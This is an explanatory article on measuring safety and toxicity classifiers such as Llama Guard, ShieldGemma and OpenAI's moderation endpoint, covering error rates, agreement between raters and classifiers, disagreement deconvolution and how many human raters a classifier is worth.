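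The two extremes here are OpenAI's omni-moderation endpoint, which missed more than half of the harmful questions, and a small Llama Guard, which missed almost none but blocked 7.4% of benign questions. At least part of this difference comes from their thresholds. If omni-moderation's scores for harmful and benign questions follow two bell curves of equal width, the measured rates put the centres of the curves 2.8 standard deviations apart. Under that assumption, if OpenAI lowered the threshold until it also blocked 7.4% of benign questions, it would block about 91% of harmful ones. Llama Guard's lead on harmful questions would shrink from 53 percentage points to eight.

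That calculation is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and the estimate depends on just two wrongly blocked questions. The result would be 96% if the true false-positive rate were 0.05%, and 82% if it were 0.7%. If Li and colleagues published the scores, readers could compare the classifiers directly at equal false-positive rates.

Policy may still play a part. OpenAI's categories cover instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts, so they should include most of the ten medical categories. But about 40% of the questions have a professional or forensic framing, which can make a request for dangerous information look like ordinary clinical work.

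This framing also includes the borderline cases that BELLS-O left out. Li and colleagues report that Llama Guard wrongly blocked some benign questions, including one about which substances cause a brief loss of consciousness and how easily screening misses them. Either a toxicologist or a poisoner might ask this, so raters who saw only the text could easily disagree. The team also rated 37 of its harmful questions as low risk and 162 as medium risk, so some of the misses on this test may reflect a more permissive standard.

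ShieldGemma's results show how much the set-up can matter. The 2-billion-parameter version blocked about 95% of the harmful medical questions but only 18% of the harmful BELLS-O prompts, so neither figure describes ShieldGemma in general. Google gave ShieldGemma policies for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so it would be expected to miss some BELLS-O categories. But it also caught only 3% of hate speech and 4% of sexual content, which those policies cover, compared with 58% of prompts about weapons of mass destruction. This may be because the BELLS-O run applied only the policy on dangerous content.

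### Agreement between classifiers

Two classifiers can have the same recall and still miss different harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues compared the five systems with the highest recall in pairs, counting the harmful prompts that one system caught and the other missed. These counts are enough to calculate an approximate kappa for each pair, as for two raters.

OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b and the small Mistral model differed by less than one point in recall, but they often missed different prompts. The Mistral model missed 54 that gpt-oss-120b caught, gpt-oss-120b missed 50 that the Mistral model caught, and both missed only about 23. Their kappa on the harmful prompts was about 0.26. Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian agreed more often, with a kappa of about 0.69. Both missed about 47 prompts, and about 38 more were missed by only one of the two. The kappas for the other eight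 pairs fall between these two.

The kappas are low partly because the calculation excludes benign prompts. Adding the 300 benign prompts, which both systems almost always passed, would raise the kappa between gpt-oss-120b and the Mistral model from 0.26 to about 0.8 without changing their disagreements about harmful prompts.

Agreement between classifiers matters most when researchers use them in place of human raters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied whether language models give more harmful answers when they can draw on retrieved documents. Five models answered 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles, and three classifiers labeled the replies: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma-2B and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it.

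The three classifiers behind this majority label follow different policies. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, ShieldGemma uses Google's four policies, and WildGuard covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. When one policy leaves out a harm, the other two classifiers must both flag a reply for it to count as unsafe. If all three covered the harm and each independently caught 90% of harmful replies, the majority would catch 97%. If one never flagged it, the majority would catch only 81%, so the measured rate of harmful replies would drop even though the replies were the same.

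Nonviolent crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks account for 96 of the 346 questions, and ShieldGemma flagged none of the 100 harmful replies about cyberattacks in BELLS-O. ShieldGemma's results may be better in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which applied all four policies and flagged a reply if it scored above 0.5 on any of them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had a language model check whether each reply contained the expected harmful answer. On 100 examples, it agreed with human raters 95% to 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. Comparing a reply with a reference answer is a much more factual task than judging harm, so this agreement doesn't apply to the safety labels. The models gave accurate answers to harmful questions more often than the classifiers' majority label was "unsafe".

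### Error rates that platforms publish

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to report at least once a year on their content moderation. For automated tools, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The article doesn't specify a reference label, so the meaning of an error rate depends on how the platform measured it. A platform could have moderators recheck a random sample of automated decisions, or count the decisions it reversed after users appealed. Counting reversals can produce a much lower figure. If a classifier removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 100 of the wrongful removals, the error rate based on appeals is 1% instead of 10%. In both cases, the reference is a moderator's reading of the platform's own rules. Neither method measures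 recall unless the platform also checks posts that the classifier left online.

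## When disagreement between raters limits a classifier's score

Disagreement between raters limits some scores, but a classifier can score above 80% even when two people agree on only 80% of items. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found the claim that it can't in research papers, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors. People use the word "ceiling" for three quantities: how often two raters agree, how often a classifier can match a single rater, and how often it can match the majority label.

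### Three quantities called a ceiling

All three depend on an item's vote share, p. A rater picked at random calls the item harmful with probability p and acceptable with probability 1 − p.

- Two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They both say "harmful" with probability p × p and both say "acceptable" with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p).
- A classifier can match a random rater with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two shares. It has to give one verdict per item, so the best it can do is give the more popular one.
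- A classifier can match the majority label every time. Once researchers have fixed the labels, each item has one right answer, and disagreement doesn't prevent a score of 100%.

| Vote share | Agreement between two raters | Best accuracy against one rater | Best accuracy against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% | 100% |
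| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 95% | 100% |

A classifier can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other because it can always give the majority verdict, while a rater sometimes holds the minority view. If d is the difference between the majority and minority shares (0.6 when raters split 80 to 20), two raters agree with probability ½ + d²/2, and the best possible classifier matches a rater with probability ½ + d/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the classifier's probability is at least as high.

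With these formulas, a published agreement rate is enough to bound the best possible accuracy against one rater. If two raters agree on a share A of all items, that accuracy is between A and ½ + ½√(2A − 1). The BeaverTails raters agreed on about 82% of question-answer pairs, so the best possible classifier would match a randomly chosen rater on between 82% and 90% of them. It would be 82% if all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, and 90% if the disagreement were spread equally over every pair.

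### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 comments, 900 have a vote share of 0.05, 60 have 0.6 and 40 have 0.95. An oracle classifier, which would always output the majority label, would flag only the last two groups. The table gives the average results when a random rater judges every comment.

| Comments | Vote share | Oracle's verdict | Rater says "harmful" | Oracle matches rater | Two raters agree |
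|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.05 | Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 814.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | Harmful | 36 | 36 | 31.2 |
| 40 | 0.95 | Harmful | 38 | 38 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | | | 119 | 929 | 881.9 |

The oracle has 100% accuracy, precision and recall against the majority labels, and 93% accuracy against an individual rater. The rater considers 74 of the 100 comments the oracle flags harmful, so the oracle's precision is 74%. The rater considers 119 comments harmful in total, so the oracle's recall is 74 of 119, or 62%.

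Two raters agree on 88% of the comments, but if one rater's verdicts are used as the reference labels, the other has only 50% precision and 50% recall. Their kappa is 0.44, close to the alpha of 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues measured on Wikipedia comments, so this amount of disagreement is realistic.

The borderline comments account for most of the lost precision, since they received 24 of the 26 flags that the rater rejects. The lost recall comes entirely from comments that 95% of raters consider acceptable, where the oracle misses 45 harmful votes. A classifier could catch those votes only by flagging comments that nearly everyone would leave up. How much this matters depends on whether the votes are genuine opinions or careless mistakes.

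The oracle has the highest possible accuracy against individual raters, but other classifiers can have higher precision or recall. Flagging only the 40 clearest comments would raise precision to 95% and lower recall to 32%. Flagging all 1,000 would raise recall to 100% and lower precision to 12%.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), a study of a cheap commercial model for moderating comments, assumes instead that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing an acceptable one. Under that assumption, a platform should remove any comment with a vote share above one sixth. If a quarter of people consider a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected loss of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, while removing it has an expected loss of 0.75. A classifier that followed this rule would agree with fewer people than the oracle does, but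 it would be the better choice for that platform.

### Classifiers that beat the agreement between raters

Richie and colleagues tested the supposed ceiling with simulated raters. In their simplest experiment, each item has a single numerical feature drawn from a bell curve, and the chance that a rater chooses the positive label rises with that number, from 27% at −1 to 50% at 0 and 73% at 1. Two raters each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression model learned from the combined labels. Both raters and the model then labelled 100 new items.

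Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against a rater was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the two raters. Its kappa against a rater was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the raters. The formulas above predict nearly the same kappas, 0.35 for a perfect classifier and 0.17 for the raters. The model learned only from noisy labels, but the noise was not systematic, so a thousand labels were enough for it to learn the more common verdict for most values of the feature.

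Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the two raters different thresholds, made them more consistent, withheld some of the raters' information from the model, and in some runs made the model's verdicts random too. The model's score was higher than the agreement between raters in 46 of the 54 combinations, even when raters had a kappa of 0.61 and different thresholds and the model lacked some of their information.

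Differences between the raters' thresholds helped the model. If one rater is strict and the other lenient, a model trained on both learns a threshold between theirs, which is closer to each rater's threshold than the two raters' thresholds are to each other.

In seven of the eight combinations where the model did worse, its verdicts were random. In the eighth, the raters were very consistent, had the same threshold and relied heavily on information that the model didn't have. A safety classifier could be in a similar position if it receives only one comment while moderators can read the whole thread.

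These are simple simulations, but Richie and colleagues also cite 20 published language-processing systems, from six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between their raters. Across runs of the simplest experiment, Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between rater agreement and model performance, so low agreement is still a sign that a classifier may score poorly.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) may provide an example of rater disagreement limiting a safety classifier's score. Five of its authors labelled 1,000 chatbot replies, with three people per reply. Excluding "uncertain" labels, Llama Guard 3 agreed with them 77.67% of the time on average, and the agreement rate among the three raters was 75.48%. The comparison depends on what 75.48% measures. If it is the share of replies on which all three agreed, any two of them would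 have agreed on about 84%, because one pair out of three still agrees when one person dissents. Llama Guard's agreement with the raters would then be lower than their agreement with each other.

### Majority labels from small panels

A classifier can match a fixed set of majority labels perfectly, but a different panel might have produced different labels. If 60% of all raters would call an item harmful, a panel of five has a 68% chance of a "harmful" majority. Two independent panels of five would then agree on that item about 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), only slightly more than the 52% for two individual raters.

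Larger panels help slowly:

| Raters per panel | Chance of a "harmful" majority | Chance that two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | 79% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters per item so that majorities are statistically significant. Even with 15 raters, a second panel of the same size would reverse about a third of the labels on items where 60% of raters favor one label. Where 80% do, the two panels would agree more than 99% of the time.

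If researchers in the worked example hired five raters per comment and used their majority vote as the reference label, about 19 of the 60 borderline comments would be labeled "acceptable", and about one of the 900 mostly acceptable comments would be labeled "harmful". The oracle, which knows what most people in the population think, would now have an average accuracy of 98% and a precision of 81%. To get 100%, a classifier would have to predict which five people judged each comment.

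Datasets with one rater per item can't use a majority vote to make their labels more stable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models used as raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items. It extrapolates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels might change if different people relabelled the data. The agreement rate between human raters gives a similar estimate of about 5,500 of the 30,207 labels in the smaller version of BeaverTails.

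### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters disagree partly because they hold different opinions and partly because they misread a comment, click the wrong button or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues devised a method, disagreement deconvolution, to separate these two sources of disagreement. They want to score a classifier against each rater's primary label, the label that person would give an item most often if asked about it many times.

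They estimated how often raters depart from their primary label by using cases in which someone labelled the same item more than once. The Civil Comments data that Jigsaw used for a public competition contains 100,696 such repeated labels. If a rater has a probability f of departing from the primary label each time, the two answers differ when exactly one of them departs. The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives the flip probability:

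f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few people labelled the same comment many times, so Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 groups by vote share and estimated one flip probability, f, for each group instead of for each person and comment. In the group with vote shares between 0.55 and 0.6, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.176.

Two raters would disagree about 48% of the time on a comment with a vote share of 0.6. Raters were therefore much more consistent with themselves than with one another, and carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement on these comments. Raters may contradict themselves more often than this measurement shows, though, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

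The observed vote share p mixes the share of "harmful" primary labels, p*, with flips in both directions:

p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f

Rearranging this gives p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f). For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten and a flip probability of 0.176, p* is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), so 65% of primary labels are "toxic" and 35% are "not toxic". Random flips pull the vote share towards one half, so the correction moves it away.

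For the same comment, Gordon and colleagues give 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, and count the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. These shares are the formula's 65% and 35% multiplied by 0.824, the chance that a label hasn't flipped. The difference has little effect on the rest of the method, because it discards the 18% and the remaining labels are again about 65% toxic and 35% not toxic. But the comment ends up with about eight labels in the new test set instead of ten, so a comment counts slightly less the more often raters contradict themselves on it.

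When the flip probability f is larger than the share of minority votes, the formula gives a negative number, which Gordon and colleagues set to zero. If f were 0.12, for example, the method would ignore a single toxic vote out of ten and treat the comment as if everyone considered it acceptable. Finally, they draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier's verdict against each one.

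This correction can change scores substantially when harm is rare. If every rater in the worked example had a flip probability of 0.05, all 45 harmful votes on the 900 mostly acceptable comments would be slips. Measured against primary labels, the oracle's recall would rise from 62% to 100% and its accuracy from 93% to 98%. Its precision would rise only from 74% to 77%, because people would still disagree about the 60 borderline comments.

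### What the adjusted scores show

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an oracle classifier on the Civil Comments data. They also tried two other ways of treating the votes. The first keeps every vote as a genuine opinion. The second uses a technique from recommender systems to predict each person's votes from those of similar people, and treats any vote that differs from the prediction as a slip.

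| Source of flip probability | Average flip probability | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every vote kept | 0 | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Repeated labels | 0.122 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Recommender technique | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.623 |

An oracle that scores 1.0 on every measure against majority labels therefore misses about half of the "toxic" primary labels, according to the estimate from repeated labels. Its recall could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.62, depending on how many votes count as slips. Gordon and colleagues report a much narrower range of 0.477 to 0.496, but that range covers only the statistical uncertainty in the repeated labels.

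They also tested a real model that used a popular design from Jigsaw's competition:

| Reference labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Estimated primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

Precision barely changed. Many comments that the model flagged wrongly, judged by the majority label, had some toxic votes, so part of the population agreed with those flags. That agreement offset the disagreement with flags that were correct under the majority label.

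The model's adjusted recall of 0.499 is also slightly higher than the oracle's 0.494. The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but its other scores are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. Judging from the precision and recall figures, the model flagged about one and a half times as many comments as the oracle did, which raised its recall and lowered its precision.

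The oracle's ROC AUC isn't an upper limit either. It outputs only 0 or 1, so it can't rank a comment with a 40% vote share above one that nobody considers toxic. In the worked example, suppose half of the 900 mostly acceptable comments had a vote share of 0% and the other half had 10%. The oracle's ROC AUC against individual raters would still be 0.80, but a model that ranked comments by vote share would score 0.90.

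For a related reason, the real model's fall in ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 probably exaggerates the effect of disagreement. Gordon and colleagues intend their method to judge the single verdict a model would give in use. For yes-or-no verdicts, ROC AUC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2. If 5% to 15% of primary labels were toxic, the model's adjusted precision and recall would give a value between 0.71 and 0.74, which fits the reported 0.726. Graded scores would normally give a higher ROC AUC because they also rank the comments below the threshold.

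The 0.973, by contrast, must come from graded scores, because yes-or-no verdicts with a recall of 0.827 can't have a ROC AUC above 0.914. If the adjusted figure comes from verdicts, a like-for-like comparison would start at 0.91 or lower. The fall would still be large, but part of the published gap would come from the switch from graded scores to verdicts.

Gordon and colleagues compared toxicity with tasks on which people should agree more. An oracle's adjusted accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence and 91.1% for naming the object in a small image. It was 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages and 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles about climate change.

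People seem to disagree much more about toxicity than about what an image shows. The oracle's kappa is between 0.55 and 0.59 for toxicity and about 0.90 for the images, which have ten roughly equally common categories. The paper doesn't give an accuracy figure for toxicity, but the oracle's precision and recall imply one between 90% and 97%, again assuming that 5% to 15% of primary labels are toxic. That is similar to the accuracy for images, but it is misleadingly high because most comments are acceptable.

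To test the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases where a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, and they took the most frequent answer as the primary label. They then applied the deconvolution to just one answer from each of those raters. This brought the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to the value based on the known primary labels, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer. Most of the gap remained, so the adjusted scores are best read as rough estimates.

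It also assumes that each person has one preferred verdict. Someone who can't decide might accept either verdict, yet the classifier gets no credit for choosing the one they pick slightly less often. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future methods could weight errors by how much they matter to each rater.

The method works best with repeated labels, which few datasets contain. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a review of language-processing research, found that researchers very rarely report how often raters agree with themselves, although such reporting is common in fields like physiotherapy. Researchers without repeated labels can use the recommender technique, but on Civil Comments it gave the oracle a considerably higher recall than the repeated labels did.

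### Random errors and shared errors

Rater errors can make a classifier look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), examined this using simulated data with known correct labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added errors to imitate human raters, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They scored it on the other 1,000 against both the simulated raters' labels and the correct ones.

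When the label errors were random, the network's accuracy was higher against the correct labels than against the raters' labels. It had learned to ignore much of the noise, but its correct answers were counted as errors whenever the reference label was wrong. For example, if a classifier judged 95% of items correctly and random errors had reversed 10% of the labels, its measured accuracy would be about 86%.

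When raters instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and repeating their mistakes raised its test score. For example, if raters wrongly called 10% of comments harmful because they contained a swear word, a classifier that copied all of those errors and made its own errors on another 5% would have a measured accuracy of 95% but a true accuracy of 85%.

Measured accuracy can be misleadingly high even when raters agree closely. Reidsma and Carletta varied how strongly the items' features predicted the correct label. When the relationship was very strong, accuracy was misleadingly high only if kappa fell below about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, the problem appeared at kappas that researchers usually tolerate. When it was weak, the problem could appear even at kappas above 0.8, which many consider safe.

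Researchers can look for this problem by comparing how often each rater uses each label. In the earlier example, raters A and B each flagged 50 comments, so neither was stricter overall. If A had flagged 80 and B only 20, A would have been stricter overall, a pattern that a classifier could learn. This check won't reveal a mistake that all raters share, because such a mistake produces no disagreement.

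*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) is more optimistic about pooled labels, showing that accuracy against them can be a lower bound on accuracy against a true label that nobody has seen. This result fits the simulations with random errors. The bound fails when the classifier has learned the raters' shared errors, because the measured score is then too high.

Both papers also assume that a correct label exists. That is reasonable for a word's meaning, but for a borderline insult there may be only a distribution of opinions. A classifier that agrees with 60% of people about such an insult hasn't necessarily made a mistake just because the other 40% disagree, and there may be no correct label against which it would score higher.

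### When disagreement can't explain a low score

Yadav compared a range of classifiers on 435 Civil Comments items, half of which a majority of raters had labeled toxic. By design, the sample had a higher share of contested comments than ordinary traffic. Yadav tested all the classifiers on the same comments and labels, so the comparison can show whether disagreement between raters is enough to explain a low score.

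| Classifier | ROC AUC against the majority label |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.954 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.881 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.808 |
| WildGuard | 0.719 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 0.589 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.574 |

Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than chance. Disagreement between raters can't be the main reason, because Perspective predicted the same labels very well. Perspective had an advantage because Jigsaw trained it on Civil Comments, possibly including these items. But the original version of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments instead, also scored 0.881.

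Yadav suggests that classifiers such as Llama Guard are better suited to detecting clear policy violations than to judging degrees of rudeness. Most raters can find a comment insulting enough to call toxic even if it fits none of Llama Guard's harm categories. The low score is therefore further evidence that Llama Guard's policy differs from the raters' idea of toxicity, and it doesn't measure how well Llama Guard detects the harms its policy covers.

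At the other extreme, raters can disagree so rarely that it barely limits a classifier's score. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which presents a dataset for training safety classifiers, had a doctoral student and an undergraduate check 128 of its labels. One agreed with all 128 and the other with 127. They were reviewing existing labels and explanations, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the items from scratch. Still, if other people agreed with these labels as often, differences of opinion couldn't explain why a classifier scored only 80% on the dataset.

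Platforms can also try to predict which comments people will disagree about and send those to moderators. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a model to predict toxicity and the amount of disagreement, so that moderators can decide how contested a comment must be before they review it. A simpler approach is to send moderators the comments that a classifier scores near 0.5, but this works only if the classifier is uncertain about the same comments that people disagree about.

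Yadav measured how well a score's closeness to 0.5 identified the comments on which raters disagreed most. Perspective had a ROC AUC of 0.748, the general language model gpt-oss-120b had 0.582, and the cheap commercial model had 0.562. For instance, the commercial model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 59% of raters considered it toxic. A moderator who reviewed only the comments that the model scored near 0.5 would miss it.

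Sending contested comments to moderators may not save a platform money. In Yadav's cost model, a human review costs half as much as wrongly removing an acceptable comment. If raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has the same expected cost as reviewing it, because there is a 50% chance that a given person would consider it acceptable. The review might still be worthwhile if a moderator can apply a rule or see context that the raters lacked.

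## How many human raters a classifier is worth

People sometimes disagree about harm, so a platform choosing between a classifier and human moderators needs to know how both would score on the same test. Researchers score small panels of raters as if they were classifiers and look for the panel size that matches the classifier's score.

### The Wikipedia comparison

Wulczyn and colleagues call their version of this method annotator ensemble baselining. It is the basis for their claim that their personal-attack classifier was as good as three crowd workers. They took 8,000 comments from their test set, half from the random sample and half from blocked users, and collected 20 ratings per comment instead of ten. They then compared people with the classifier in five steps:

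1. For each comment, put ten randomly chosen ratings in a truth group and set the other ten aside.
2. Turn the truth group's ratings into a reference label: the majority label for ROC AUC, or the vote share for the Spearman correlation.
3. Draw a prediction group of one to ten from the other ratings, and use its share of "attack" votes as its score for the comment.
4. Compare the prediction group's scores and the classifier's scores with the same reference labels.
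5. Repeat the process 25 times with new random splits and average the results.

For example, if two of the three people in a prediction group call a comment an attack, the group's score is 0.67. The people in the group vary because no worker rated all 8,000 comments.

| Predictor | ROC AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 raters | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 raters | 0.971 | 0.683 |
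| 7 raters | 0.978 | 0.699 |
| 10 raters | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The classifier beat three raters on both measures. It matched five raters on ROC AUC, where the difference was smaller than the statistical uncertainty, but did worse than them on Spearman correlation. Linear interpolation between the panel sizes in the table puts it at about 5.2 raters by ROC AUC and 3.7 by Spearman correlation, so "three crowd workers" is a cautious summary.

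The ROC AUC result somewhat overstates how well the classifier compares with human raters, because each rater could only answer yes or no, and yes-or-no answers normally get a lower ROC AUC than graded scores. Raters using a five-point scale would probably have been harder to match.

The study also compared the classifier only with crowd workers. The whole labelling project used 4,053 of them, and Wulczyn and colleagues write that they know little about the workers, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's own community. A classifier that matches three crowd workers may therefore not match three experienced Wikipedia moderators.

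### Objectivity and equanimity

To calculate ROC AUC, Wulczyn and colleagues treated the majority judgment of ten raters as the right answer. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021, since revised), Resnick, Kong and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake. They recommend choosing a scoring method based on whether the task has two properties, objectivity and equanimity.

A task is objective if each item has a correct label that doesn't depend on people's opinions. A scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, but how funny a joke is depends on the audience. Content moderation can be treated as objective or not. A platform might hold that its policy determines whether a post is dehumanising, and that raters who disagree are making errors. Or it might consider a post more dehumanising the more people find it so.

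Equanimity means that a mistake does the same harm no matter how obvious the right answer was. For a patient, a missed tumour is equally bad whether or not most radiologists would have seen it. But the hospital may care more about missing one that 90% of radiologists would have spotted, because it could face greater legal liability.

If a task lacks either property, Resnick and colleagues recommend the "subjective utility model", in which a verdict's value depends on how well it matches a randomly chosen person's judgment. Researchers should then score the classifier against one rater at a time and average the results. Using several raters makes the estimate more precise, but combining their votes into a majority label first can bias it.

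For example, if a classifier flags only comments that 60% of people consider harmful, 60% of people agree with each flag. If those flags were scored against the majority vote of a panel of raters, the classifier's measured accuracy would approach 100% as the panel grew, even though the share of people who agreed with each flag would still be 60%.

Scoring against majority labels can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 comments that most people consider harmful, 40 with a vote share of 0.95 and 60 with a vote share of 0.55. Classifier X flags only the 40 clear ones, and classifier Y flags only the 60 borderline ones.

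| | Agreement with the majority label | Agreement with a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 40% | 65% |
| Classifier Y | 60% | 35% |

Y looks better against the majority labels, but people agree with X nearly twice as often.

Under the subjective utility model, every vote counts as a genuine opinion, even a misclick. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters for contested comments because Gordon and colleagues found that raters often contradicted themselves on them.

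If a task has both properties, evaluators should score the classifier against the correct labels, which may come from a biopsy or a fraud investigation. When such labels are unavailable, Resnick and colleagues find that theory can't justify any panel size. They construct a case in which single raters rank two classifiers correctly but majority votes of three raters reverse the order.

They consider this last situation uncommon, because when nobody can observe the truth, the concept is usually subjective. That seems right for rude comments but less so for dangerous advice. Whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work is a question of fact, and the poison would harm a victim just as much if most raters missed the danger. Scoring against random crowd members would also penalise a classifier for agreeing with the experts, who were stricter than the crowd on many of the DICES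 conversations.

### From a power curve to a number of raters

Resnick and colleagues generalise the Wikipedia method with two kinds of panel. The evaluation panel, ideally one rater at a time, supplies the reference labels. The classifier and the pooled judgment of a benchmark panel are each scored on how well they predict those labels. Plotting the average score of benchmark panels against their size gives a power curve, and the classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the classifier's score. A rater equivalence of 1.96 corresponds to asking two people about 96% of the items and one person about the rest.

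The classifier and the benchmark panel must be scored against the same reference labels. Comparing a classifier's agreement with a majority label to one person's agreement with another person would be misleading, because the majority label is easier to agree with.

Resnick and colleagues prefer to score forecasts by cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to the rater's actual answer. In bits, the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability. If a forecast gave the actual answer a 50% chance, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it gave a 1% chance, the penalty is about 6.6 bits.

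The number of raters a classifier appears to be worth depends on how the benchmark panel pools its votes. If the forecast is simply the share of "harmful" votes, a lone rater's "harmful" vote becomes a forecast of 100%. In the previous section's worked example, with 900 comments at a vote share of 0.05, 60 at 0.6 and 40 at 0.95, a second rater would agree with that vote only about half the time. Poor pooling lowers the panel's score, which makes the classifier seem to be worth more raters than it is.

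Their alternative, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, uses the other items to estimate how often a given set of votes is followed by a "harmful" vote. In the worked example, it would forecast a 12% chance of a "harmful" vote before seeing any votes, 50% after one "harmful" vote, 79% after two, and 7% instead of 0% after one "acceptable" vote. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough items, no other way of pooling anonymous votes gives a better expected cross-entropy.

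The power curve for this example flattens quickly:

| Raters in the benchmark panel | Cross-entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.527 |
| 1 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.371 |
| Unlimited | 0.327 |

A classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.380 would be worth about 2.5 raters. The first rater improves the forecast by 0.095 bits and the third by only 0.020, so a small error in the classifier's score changes its rater equivalence much more when the classifier is worth more raters. Once additional raters barely improve the forecast, a difference of several raters may correspond to a tiny difference in performance.

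### Rater equivalence in practice

Resnick and colleagues reanalysed Wulczyn and colleagues' personal-attack classifier using 2,000 comments from the published data. The classifier was worth 4.24 raters when they used single raters as the reference, cross-entropy as the score and the Bayesian combiner. Calibrating its scores raised this to 7.63, although its ROC AUC barely changed. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals because the power curve is flat in that region.

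The two figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that the original researchers underestimated their classifier. The original researchers measured how well a panel ranks comments by the pooled opinion of ten people, while Resnick and colleagues measured how well a panel predicts the next person's vote.

Resnick and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to the mix of comments, because the 2017 comparison included extra comments from blocked users, whereas they drew a uniform random sample from the published data. But about two thirds of the published comments come from blocked users, compared with half of those in the 2017 comparison. Unless they left out blocked users' comments, their sample probably had more attacks than the 2017 comparison did.

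The other case studies, which aren't about harm, show that conventional scores can make a classifier look more useful than it is. One classifier predicted whether crowd workers would call a news event "certainly accurate", and its published precision and recall were between 50% and 75%. Its rater equivalence was 0.48, meaning that it worked as well as asking one person about 48% of the events and giving the average forecast for the rest. Workers gave the "certainly accurate" label 79.7% of the time overall, and the classifier's four levels of confidence corresponded to rates between 77.6% and 83.1%, so its output added almost no information.

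The other case study used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. The Reddit votes were worth 2.39 raters when the benchmark panel used the Bayesian combiner and 11.41 when it used simple vote shares. The second figure is nearly five times the first only because simple vote shares pooled the panel's votes poorly.

Llama Guard did slightly worse than a single human rater in a small comparison in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a thesis that includes work on automatically generating prompts to provoke harmful replies. Four of the researchers judged 100 items. Llama Guard agreed with them 78% of the time, and they agreed with one another 83% of the time. The comparison is fair if both figures are averages over pairs, because each then measures agreement with one person's verdict.

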